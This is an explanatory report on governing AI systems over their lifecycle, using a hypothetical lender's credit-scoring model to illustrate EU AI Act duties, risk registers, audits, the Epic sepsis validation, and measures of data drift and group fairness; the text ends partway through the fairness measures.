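# Lifecycle risk governance for AI systems: finding risks, assigning responsibility, investigating failures and correcting them

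## The AI lifecycle and the stages of risk governance

Lifecycle risk governance is the oversight of an AI system from the first design decisions until its owner switches it off. It is a repeating sequence in which people identify what could go wrong, monitor the system in use, assign responsibility for it, investigate failures, correct them and verify that the correction worked. This work usually involves more than one organisation. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name, while the deployer uses it in its own work. A governance body is any group with authority to approve, stop or investigate the system, such as a company's risk committee or a public regulator.

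A simpler arrangement is a single release gate, a decision point that a system may not pass until someone has reviewed specified evidence and a named person has approved it. Release gates remain necessary, but an approval is a judgment about a system at one moment, and both the system and its surroundings keep changing afterwards.

### A lender and its credit model

Suppose a lender (the deployer) buys a credit-scoring model from a software vendor (the provider). The lender receives 5,000 applications a month, 4,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, which differ in a legally protected characteristic such as ethnic origin. At release, the lender approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, or 2,400 and 540 loans a month. The selection-rate ratio, one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by that of the most favoured group, is 0.54/0.60, or 0.90. The six-point gap alone does not establish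 whether there is discrimination, since the groups may differ in income or existing debt. The lender's risk committee reviews these figures and approves the model.

Some time later, the lender starts refusing applicants who would have repaid. The overall approval rate, 58.8% at release, would show little sign of a problem in group B. Because that group makes up only a fifth of applicants, a ten-point fall in its approval rate would lower the overall rate by two points.

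### Why one approval is not enough

In conventional software the code determines the behaviour, so a test that passes today should pass next year if nobody edits the code. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) explains why this does not hold for AI systems by describing a system as a configuration c = (k, d, f, θ, p, e), where k is the code, d a snapshot of the data, f the definitions that turn raw data into model inputs, θ the trained model's parameters, p any prompts, and e the computing environment. The behaviour B(c) depends on all six, so it can change even if the code does not. A specification S consists of a set of evaluation data, a list of measures (such as accuracy or the gap between groups) and a limit for each measure. The configurations that meet every limit form the acceptance region A(S), and a release gate tests whether c lies inside it.

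Such a gate can be wrong on the day, because testers see only a sample. Alenezi therefore calls a gate statistically sound at level δ if it accepts an unacceptable configuration with a probability of at most δ. The more serious trouble is that a gate can be right on the day and out of date a year later. The cases that reach the system come from a distribution P_t that shifts with time t, so a configuration that lay inside the acceptance region at release can end up outside it although nobody has touched any of its parts. The aim is then a condition to maintain for as long as the system runs:

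c_t ∈ A(S_t) for all t.

The specification also has a subscript, because its limits and evaluation data must be updated as the law and the population change. This argument concerns what can happen and doesn't estimate the rate at which approved systems go bad. Alenezi considers the direction of the change in engineering practice well established in the literature, but its size poorly measured.

A recession or a new advertising campaign may bring the lender applicants unlike those in the data the vendor used to build the model. This change in the inputs is called data drift. Concept drift is a change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome, as when a given level of debt becomes a weaker predictor of default. Loan officers who at first treated the score as one consideration among several may end up following it without checking it. A supplier, such as the credit bureau that sells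 the lender repayment histories, may start to record missed payments differently. The vendor may also retrain the model and release a new version, so that the lender is no longer using the system the committee approved. Only this last change would appear in a log of model releases.

### The stages and the sequence laid over them

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose AI principles many governments have endorsed, lists seven in the 2024 revision of those principles: plan and design, collect and process data, build or adapt models, test and validate, deploy, operate and monitor, and retire. The OECD adds that the stages often repeat and need not follow that order. ISO/IEC 5338, a 2023 international standard, describes processes, which are the recurring jobs people do within the stages. According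 to Alenezi, it embeds AI-specific processes in the existing standards for systems and software engineering. One of these processes is continuous validation, the repeated testing of a system already in use.

The table's eight stages closely follow the OECD's list, except that change is a separate stage. This is because a change to a running system needs much of the same scrutiny as a new system.

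| Lifecycle stage | Governance work | Where a bad finding leads |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Identify risks; assign an owner to each | A different design, or no system |
| Data | Identify gaps and errors; record sources | Design, if the data cannot support the purpose |
| Building | Identify weaknesses in the model; record versions | Data or design |
| Testing | Measure results against limits set at the design stage | Building, data or design |
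| Release | Accept or refuse the remaining risk | Whichever earlier stage can reduce the risk |
| Operation | Monitor; investigate failures | Change, suspension or retirement |
| Change | Correct; verify the correction | Testing and a new release gate, or design if the purpose was at fault |
| Retirement | Check that nobody still relies on the system; keep the records | Design of the successor |

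The six steps of the sequence need some fixed vocabulary.

- Identify. Provider and deployer work out what harm the system could do and add safeguards. The residual risk is what remains afterwards, and someone must accept or refuse it.
- Monitor. Post-market monitoring is the planned collection and analysis of data on how a system performs after release.
- Assign. The organisations decide in advance who must do, approve or answer for each task.
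- Investigate. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to one. Investigators look for the root cause, an underlying cause whose removal would prevent the failure or make its recurrence much less likely.
- Correct. Containment limits harm before anyone knows the cause, for example by sending all refusals to a human reviewer. Corrective action removes the cause of a failure that has happened, and preventive action removes the cause of one that has not happened yet.
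- Verify. An effectiveness check tests whether the corrective action worked, against criteria that the organisation set beforehand.

The steps do not have to happen in the order listed. Responsibility has to be settled before release, since a lender that waits for a failure before asking who must fix the model will still be negotiating with its vendor while applicants are wrongly refused. The steps also run at different speeds. Alenezi separates a code loop, a data loop and a model loop, each with its own pace, and argues that engineers should connect them through agreed interfaces and shared records instead of forcing them onto one schedule. For governance, this means that a problem found in operation needs a route to whoever controls the faulty part. If the credit bureau's coding caused the lender's bad refusals, retraining the model leaves the cause in place, and if the vendor never meant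 the model for this kind of loan, the finding should go back to the design stage.

"Attribution" has two meanings in this field, and writers often switch between them. Responsibility allocation means deciding in advance who must do, approve or answer for each task. Causal attribution means establishing, after a failure, which component, decision or condition produced it. For example, the lender's contract may make the vendor answerable for the model's accuracy, but an investigation may trace the bad refusals to the lender's own data feed. Someone who took the contract as a finding about causes would then repair the vendor's model instead of the data feed. The opposite mistake is to infer responsibility from the cause, which would let a lender disown its own refusals by pointing to a fault in the vendor's model.

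### Where the idea came from

The practice of checking a process and correcting it in a repeated loop is older than computing. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, devised charts that separate ordinary variation in a manufacturing process from variation with a particular cause worth finding. W. Edwards Deming taught these methods in Japan from 1950, and that work led to the plan-do-check-act cycle, which is the basis of modern quality-management standards.

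Medicine added surveillance after approval because trials are too small to rule out rare side effects. If a trial of n patients finds no cases of a side effect, the 95% upper bound on its true rate is roughly 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, which would injure a thousand patients if a million people took the drug. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before manufacturers withdrew it in 1961. This pushed governments to act, and in 1964 Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme for doctors to report suspected reactions. Regulators of medical devices later required manufacturers to investigate complaints and to keep formal procedures for corrective and preventive action. The analogy with AI is good but imperfect, because a vendor can replace a model overnight, while a drug's molecule stays the same after approval.

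Banks encountered the problem with their own statistical models. The model risk guidance that US supervisors issued in 2011 already treated validation as ongoing and extended it to models bought from vendors.

### Three frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, applies to any sector and divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and runs through the other three. Map establishes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks. Manage covers the decisions that follow, including whether to proceed, how to respond to incidents and when to take a system out of service. Investigation and correction fall mostly under Manage, and assigning responsibility mostly under Govern. The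 framework sets no numerical limits, so the lender could follow it fully and still have to decide for itself whether a ratio of 0.90 is good enough.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which it controls its AI work. It follows the plan-do-check-act pattern of other ISO management standards. An organisation must assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls and justify the choice, audit itself, and correct failures to meet its own requirements. The standard also explicitly requires it to review whether each correction worked. An outside auditor can certify that the management system complies, but this does not certify the AI systems themselves, so a certified vendor may still sell a poor credit model.

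The EU AI Act is binding law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: banned practices, high-risk uses, uses that carry transparency duties, and the rest, for which the Act sets no requirements. When the Commission prepared its proposal, it expected this last group to include about 85% of AI systems, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU product laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which lists sensitive areas such as employment and education. Annex III includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* notes, so a lender using one in the EU would have a high-risk system. Before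 sale, the provider must, among other things, manage risks, govern its data, provide for logs and human oversight, and register the system in an EU database. After sale, Article 72 requires the provider to monitor performance. Article 73 requires it to report any serious incident to the authorities, investigate and take corrective action, but doesn't expressly require it to check afterwards that the correction worked. A substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. The lender must itself assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it, as the commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains.

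### When the Act's duties begin

Most of the high-risk regime is not yet in operation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were late. The core rules now apply to Annex III systems, including the lender's model, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

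Sources give different dates for the amendment's adoption. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research-service briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* records votes by the Parliament on 16 June and by the Council on 29 June, and a footnote in the adopted text from the Council of the European Union (2026) confirms those votes. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the act 8 July 2026. It was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

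The starting date for Articles 72 and 73 is harder to determine. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a policy tracker, likewise treats both articles as applicable since then to AI in many regulated products. But the duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, belongs to the postponed Section 1. Until Article 6 applies, there are no systems to which the duties can apply. The amended Article 111(2) supports this reading. It exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant Chapter III date from everything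 in the Act except the bans, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

The better reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026 but begin to bind in practice in December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* is consistent with this, since it does not list monitoring or incident reporting for high-risk systems among the rules enforced from August 2026. This reading is an inference from the structure of the text, and a regulator could reply that legislators who wanted to postpone the two articles would have listed them among the postponed provisions.

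Article 111(2) exempts the lender's model from the high-risk rules if the vendor first sold it before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change significantly after that date. A repair that significantly changes the design would make all of those rules apply, including the conformity assessment. Correcting a bad model could therefore cost the vendor more in compliance than leaving it alone.

A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal, is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing. The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management for providers, which CEN-CENELEC's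 *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* summarises the unfinished standard closest to lifecycle governance. The draft sets out a process for identifying hazards, estimating and controlling risks, and monitoring whether the controls work, throughout the system's life. It also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk. The German standards institute DIN (2026) held its public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November. For now, the lender's vendor can obtain a presumption of conformity for how it manages quality, but not for how it manages the credit model's risks.

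## Identifying risks before release

The European standard on AI risk management is still a draft, but the AI Act itself describes the work in some detail. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an official web copy of the amended text, sets out four steps that the provider of a high-risk system must repeat throughout its life:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
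2. Estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that post-market monitoring brings to light.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. It must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system to be acceptable. The Act gives no figure for "acceptable". Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness, and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* traces these advance controls to the legal principles of precaution and proportionality and proposes criteria for calibrating them, but a provider still has to choose its own limits.

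Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must adopt measures against foreseeable misuse. Step 4 refers only to the risks found in step 1, which covers intended use, while misuse first appears in step 2. A later paragraph refers to risks identified and evaluated under all the steps, so the safer reading is that foreseeable misuse needs measures too. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the lender pays its loan officers a bonus for every refusal, Article 9 does not cover the resulting risk because the vendor cannot remove it through design.

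To carry out these duties before a release, a team first writes down the system's purpose and likely misuses, lists the people it could harm, and traces each hazard to the lifecycle stage where it arises. The team then rates each hazard, chooses safeguards, records the residual risk, and takes the result to a release gate.

### Purpose, misuse and the people affected

A system's stated purpose has to be narrow enough to test. "Assess creditworthiness" is too vague. The lender's vendor might instead write that the model estimates the probability that an applicant for a personal loan will miss three payments within two years, and that the estimate is meant to aid a loan officer. It is then easy to foresee misuses, such as applying the score to small-business loans, using it to set interest rates, or refusing everyone below a cut-off without a human decision.

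Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that medical-device makers already base the level of design control on a device's intended use. The same image-recognition algorithm carries very different risks depending on whether it is used to detect cats or tumours.

The list of people affected starts with the applicants and should separate out those the model may treat differently, such as people with irregular earnings or no borrowing history. It should also include people who never apply, such as a partner who depends on the loan. The vendor knows little about the lender's customers, so much of this work falls to the lender, as deployer. The AI Act requires some deployers to do it.

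That duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, a written forecast of how a particular use of a system may affect people's rights. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) lists who must prepare one: public bodies, providers of public services, and financial or insurance firms that use AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment in some kinds of insurance. The lender must describe the process in which it will use the model, how long and how often it will use it, the groups affected, the specific harms they may suffer and the arrangements for human oversight. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* adds the last requirement, which is to describe the measures the lender will take if the risks materialise, including internal governance and a way for people to complain.

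The lender may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, or on one by the provider, but it must update the information when any element changes. It must then notify the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act, of the results. Article 27 does not require the authority's approval before the lender starts using the system. CECU, a Spanish consumer federation, criticises the article for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards.

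On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the questionnaire these deployers will have to complete. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the order of Article 27. An explanatory notice covers who must do the assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's own duties. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their own systems. The lender can therefore practise the assessment before the duty begins in December 2027, but the form is not yet final.

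The lender may miss harms beyond privacy if it simply reuses the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law already requires for risky processing of personal data. In principle that assessment covers more than privacy, but in practice it rarely does, according to Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), a May note for EU-funded researchers. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) reports the note's argument that assessors justify their decisions in the categories of data protection law, which hides the reasoning about other rights. An assessor could find that the lender stores income data lawfully and never ask whether the model refuses the wrong people. The note is advice, not official guidance, although its annex lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection.

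### Tracing harm to a lifecycle stage

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identify seven sources of harm, each tied to a point in the building or use of a machine-learning model. These replace the common diagnosis that "the data is biased", which gives an engineer little to work on. They use "bias" for all seven sources, though they admit the word is overloaded.

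| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world accurately, but the world is unequal | Language models learn from news text to link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few cases from part of the population | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard photo collection, came from the US and 2.1% from India; models trained on it recognise Indian bridegrooms less well |
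| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or differs in quality between groups | Arrests stand in for crime, although police patrol some communities more heavily |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | General text tools read local rap lyrics in Chicago teenagers' posts as threats |
| Learning bias | A modelling choice widens gaps in performance | Engineers shrink a model to save computing power, and it loses most accuracy on rare cases |
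| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people who will meet the system | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face benchmarks, so tests missed the high error rates for them |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than what its builders tested | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

Knowing the source of a problem helps developers choose a remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of female patients, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women poorly, so he also adds data on women. His model doesn't improve, because its training labels are human ratings of past candidates and every new record reflects the same prejudice.

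Whether a fix can remove a bias depends on where the bias enters the system. Let X be people's true characteristics and Y the true outcome. A sampling process s selects some people, and measurement processes r and t turn their X and Y into recorded versions X′ and Y′. Training produces a function f from X′ to Y′. An evaluation process k scores f on test data, and a decision process h combines f's prediction with everything else that affects the final decision. Collecting more data changes s, so it can repair representation bias, but it doesn't change r or t and so can't repair measurement bias. Deployment bias arises in h, so retraining the model may do nothing to fix it.

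The lender's model could go wrong at several of these points. Repayment records exist only for people who received loans, so the training sample leaves out everyone whom earlier lenders turned away, which is a problem in s. If the income field counts only wages from a main employer, applicants with two jobs appear to earn less than they do, which is a problem in r. If loan officers begin to treat the score as a final decision, h changes even though the model stays the same.

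Suresh and Guttag deliberately give no checklist of fixes, and their categories overlap. A later NIST publication, from 2022, on identifying and managing bias in AI also sorts biases by source, grouping them as systemic, statistical and computational, or human. This grouping gives more weight to institutions and users than a scheme organised around the machine-learning pipeline does. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could affect safety or rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

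### An audit during development

A company can have a list of possible harms without anyone checking for them. Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed an internal audit that runs alongside development and ends before launch. They named it SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

During scoping, the auditors confirm what the product is for and which principles it must satisfy. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment. During mapping, they establish who built what, producing a map of the people involved and a record of interviews with engineers, which can reveal choices that the official metrics don't show. Also during mapping, they begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering technique in which a team examines how each part of a design could fail and what would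 happen if it did.

During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather a "datasheet" on the origin and contents of each dataset and a "model card" on the model's intended use and its performance for different groups. If documents are missing, the auditors may write them or require the team to do so. Testing then concentrates on the failures that the earlier analysis ranked highest. It includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The outputs of testing are the test results and a chart that rates each risk by likelihood and severity.

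In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from the first stage. They update the risk analysis, agree on a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report. They also assemble a design history file, from which an outsider could reconstruct the main decisions. This idea also comes from medical devices.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two invented clients. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the audit leads to more varied training data and an opt-in screen. For a tool that screens reports of child abuse, where a missed case can lead to a death and a false alarm can break up a family, they conclude that the company may have to stall or cancel the project. These examples show how the audit works, but they are not evidence that it prevents harm. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company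 they examine, and that the procedure does not specify how large a difference in performance between groups is acceptable.

The main advantage of an internal audit is that insiders can see training data and earlier versions of the model, while outside auditors can often test only its outputs. When a lender buys a model, however, the insiders are the vendor's staff. The lender would have to ask for the model card, datasheets and test results in its contract, and supply its own impact assessment.

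Lawmakers have since made parts of this procedure compulsory. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to prepare technical documentation, which resembles the design history file, and keep it for ten years. A New York City law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools from an independent auditor.

### Rating the risks, and the problem with scores

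Most teams can't investigate every hazard equally, so they rank them. A common method scores each hazard's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. Because the scores are only ranks, the distance between a 2 and a 4 has no fixed meaning, and the product is not a true measurement even though it looks like one.

Suppose the lender considers two faults. A printing error that leads to about 20 wrong refusals has an 80% chance of happening in any year, and the team gives it 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity. A failure of the income data has a 10% chance but would cause 2,000 wrong refusals, so it gets 2 for likelihood and 4 for severity. Multiplying the ratings gives both faults a score of 8, but the expected number of wrong refusals is 16 a year for the first and 200 for the second. The scores also depend on how the team labels its scale. If it had labelled its five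 severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the income fault would have scored twice as high as the printing error. More generally, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can give the same rating to very different risks, and can do worse than a random ranking when frequent harms tend to be small and rare ones large.

Defenders can reply that the score only decides what to examine first, and that a rough ranking is better than an engineer's unrecorded hunch. Another response is to stop using numbers. In Mantelero's note, as Rijo describes it, assessors rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, weighing how likely, how serious and how hard to undo the harm would be, and how many people are exposed to it. They do not average across rights, so a mild effect on privacy cannot offset a severe one on equal treatment.

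This removes the arithmetic, but four levels can still put very different risks in the same category. The objection seems right about multiplied scores but weaker against ratings in general, if the team writes down what each level means. A colleague can dispute a claim such as "High severity: more than 500 wrong refusals". Where the team has real frequencies and counts, it should use them directly. Article 9 does not require a combined score, only a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

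### Safeguards and the lender's register entry

Under Article 9, the provider should first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If income data is unreliable, for example, the provider could design the model to return no score when income is missing, instead of treating it as zero. It could then check the data regularly as a control, and give loan officers a note explaining what the income field covers, though the note alone would be a poor substitute for the first two measures.

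The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* catalogues 2,206 measures proposed in 47 frameworks published between 2018 and 2026, and sorts them by who should act and at which lifecycle stage. It does not establish which measures organisations use or which ones work.

Teams record the results in a risk register, which has one entry for each risk. Raji and colleagues describe auditors who build one by asking product teams "what could go wrong" at every step. Many registers give only a description and a colour for each risk, so they give nobody a task. A usable entry specifies who is responsible, what they should measure and when they should act. The lender's entry might read as follows, with invented figures.

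| Field | Entry: income data becomes unreliable |
|---|---|
| Cause | The payroll-data supplier changes its format, or the lender's software misreads it, for example by recording weekly pay as monthly |
| Harm | The model underestimates some applicants' income and the lender refuses people who would have repaid; people with several employers are most exposed |
| Rating | Likelihood medium: the supplier has changed its format twice in five years. Severity high: one fault could cause more than 500 wrong refusals |
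| Owner | The lender's head of credit data, by name, with a named deputy |
| Measure | Each month, staff compare recorded income with payslips for 200 random applicants from each group and count errors of more than 10% |
| Threshold | 16 errors in either group's sample; the rate at release was 4%, or 8 in 200 |
| Response | The same day, send refusals to a human reviewer and notify the supplier and the vendor; within five working days, report to the risk committee |
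| Residual risk | A fault that starts just after a check can run for a month; the risk committee accepts this until its next yearly review |

The threshold follows from the sample size. If the true error rate stays at 4% in both groups, one of the samples will reach 16 errors by chance about once in six years, so the owner will seldom raise a false alarm. If the rate triples to 12%, a single monthly check will catch it more than nine times in ten. If it rises to 8%, each check has only about an even chance of catching it. A committee that finds this too weak can use a larger sample. The groups are sampled separately because a sample of 400 from all applicants would contain only about 80 from group B.

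### The release gate and the evidence behind it

AI Forum New Zealand's *Formalise AI Lifecycle Controls, Roles & Approval Gates* advises organisations to decide in advance who approves each release gate and which documents it requires at minimum, to tell teams when to escalate, and to build the checks into their existing project management. The lender's committee could approve the model for personal loans only, send it back for more testing or reject it. It should record its reasons along with its decision, because an investigator may later need to know which risks the committee saw and accepted.

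A gate can follow such a procedure and still fail if the evidence comes from the wrong place. The best-known example is a model from Epic, a large US vendor of hospital records software, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Few independent tests existed, and Epic did not publish the model's details.

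Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They retrospectively compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found a value of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

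At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so about seven alerts in eight were false. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. The study also covered a single academic hospital system and defined sepsis differently from Epic. These points may explain part of the gap, but they strengthen the case for a local test before release. A hospital that relied on the vendor's figures could not have known how much tuning the model needed.

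Epic overhauled the model in 2022, the health news site STAT reported that October. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before clinical use. The dependence on antibiotic orders had been a serious flaw, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. In a 2024 study of the original version, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, measured the effect of such signs of doctors' suspicion. The area under the curve was 0.87 for scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for suspected infection.

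The lender's committee had a similar gap in its evidence, because the approval rates it saw, 60% and 54%, did not show whether the model's decisions were right. The lender could check this by running the model on applications from two or three years earlier and comparing its scores with who repaid, separately for each group. That test would still miss the applicants the lender had refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The committee would have to record this as a residual risk, or approve a small random sample of borderline applicants and track whether they repay.

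## Detecting bias and data drift in operation

After release, monitoring consists largely of comparing each month's new evidence with the figures the committee approved. The comparison may show that the applications have changed, that similar applicants now repay at a different rate, or that the gap between the groups has widened. Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own measure.

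### Three kinds of drift

Let X be the inputs the model receives about an applicant, Y whether the applicant repays, and P_t the distribution of both in month t, with t = 0 at release. There are two ways to factor the joint distribution:

P_t(X, Y) = P_t(Y | X) P_t(X) = P_t(X | Y) P_t(Y)

Each kind of drift is a change in one of these factors.

- Data drift means P_t(X) ≠ P_0(X). In the pure case, which statisticians call covariate shift, P(Y | X) stays the same.
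- Label drift means P_t(Y) ≠ P_0(Y). The share of applicants who would repay rises or falls. In the pure case, P(X | Y) stays the same, so those who repay look as they did before and there are simply more or fewer of them.
- Concept drift means P_t(Y | X) ≠ P_0(Y | X). Applicants with the same recorded details now repay at a different rate.

Real changes often mix the three. Suppose the lender's supplier of income data starts sending missing incomes as zero, which affects 10% of group A and 60% of group B. The applicants and their ability to repay have not changed, but the recorded incomes contain many more zeros, which is data drift. Most people with a recorded zero now have ordinary wages, and they repay more often than people with no income, so the relation between recorded income and repayment has changed as well. An engineer who looked only for data drift would still find this fault,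 but would miss pure concept drift because it leaves the inputs unchanged.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

Credit analysts usually compare inputs with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the values at release into bands, then compare the share of applicants in each band at release, e_i, with the share now, a_i:

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) ln(a_i / e_i)

The index is zero if the share of data in each band is unchanged. Otherwise it is positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. An empty band makes the logarithm undefined, so analysts merge it with a neighbouring band or add a small constant. The result also depends on where they draw the bands.

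The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bands. Let F_t(x) be the share of applicants in month t whose value is x or less. The statistic is the largest vertical distance between the current curve and the one at release:

D = max over x of |F_t(x) − F_0(x)|

If the two distributions were the same, samples of n and m applicants would give a D above about 1.36 √((n + m)/(nm)) less than 5% of the time. The test suits quantities such as income or age, but not categories without an order, such as occupation.

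Assume that at release the incomes of each group fell equally into four bands, and that the supplier's fault strikes people in every band alike. One fifth of all applicants then have a false zero. The lowest band grows from 25% to 40% of applicants and the others shrink to 20% each, so the PSI is

(0.40 − 0.25) ln(0.40/0.25) + 3 × (0.20 − 0.25) ln(0.20/0.25) = 0.070 + 0.033 ≈ 0.10.

The same calculation within each group gives very different results.

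| Measure | All applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a false zero | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Lowest income band, at release and now | 25%, 40% | 25%, 32.5% | 25%, 70% |
| Each other band, at release and now | 25%, 20% | 25%, 22.5% | 25%, 10% |
| PSI | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov D | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Approval rate, at release and now | 58.8%, 54.0% | 60%, 57% | 54%, 42% |

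By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 warrants a check, and one above 0.25 signals a major shift. The PSI for all applicants is at the very bottom of the middle range, while the PSI for group B is more than three times the upper limit. Group A supplies four fifths of the applications, which dilutes the change in the overall figure. An alert computed on the whole population may not trigger, or may be so weak that staff ignore it, as the lender's staff did, even when the data for a minority have become nearly useless.

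A simple rule that counts zero incomes would have caught the fault sooner. The lender receives about 165 applications a day, so about 33 false zeros would have arrived on the first day. Drift measures are most useful for changes that nobody thought to write a rule for.

### Measuring differences between groups

The lender can calculate the selection-rate ratio at the end of the month because it needs only the decisions. The ratio has fallen from 0.90 to 0.74 (0.42/0.57). The model now refuses 240 more applicants a month than it did at release, 120 from each group, although group A is four times as large as the other.

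Other measures take account of who would have repaid. The equal opportunity difference, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares approval rates among good payers only:

P(approved | would repay, group B) − P(approved | would repay, group A)

A value of zero means that a creditworthy applicant has the same chance of approval in either group. Calibration by group concerns the score instead. If the model estimates a probability of repayment s, then a share s of the applicants with that score should repay, in each group separately:

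P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s and group g

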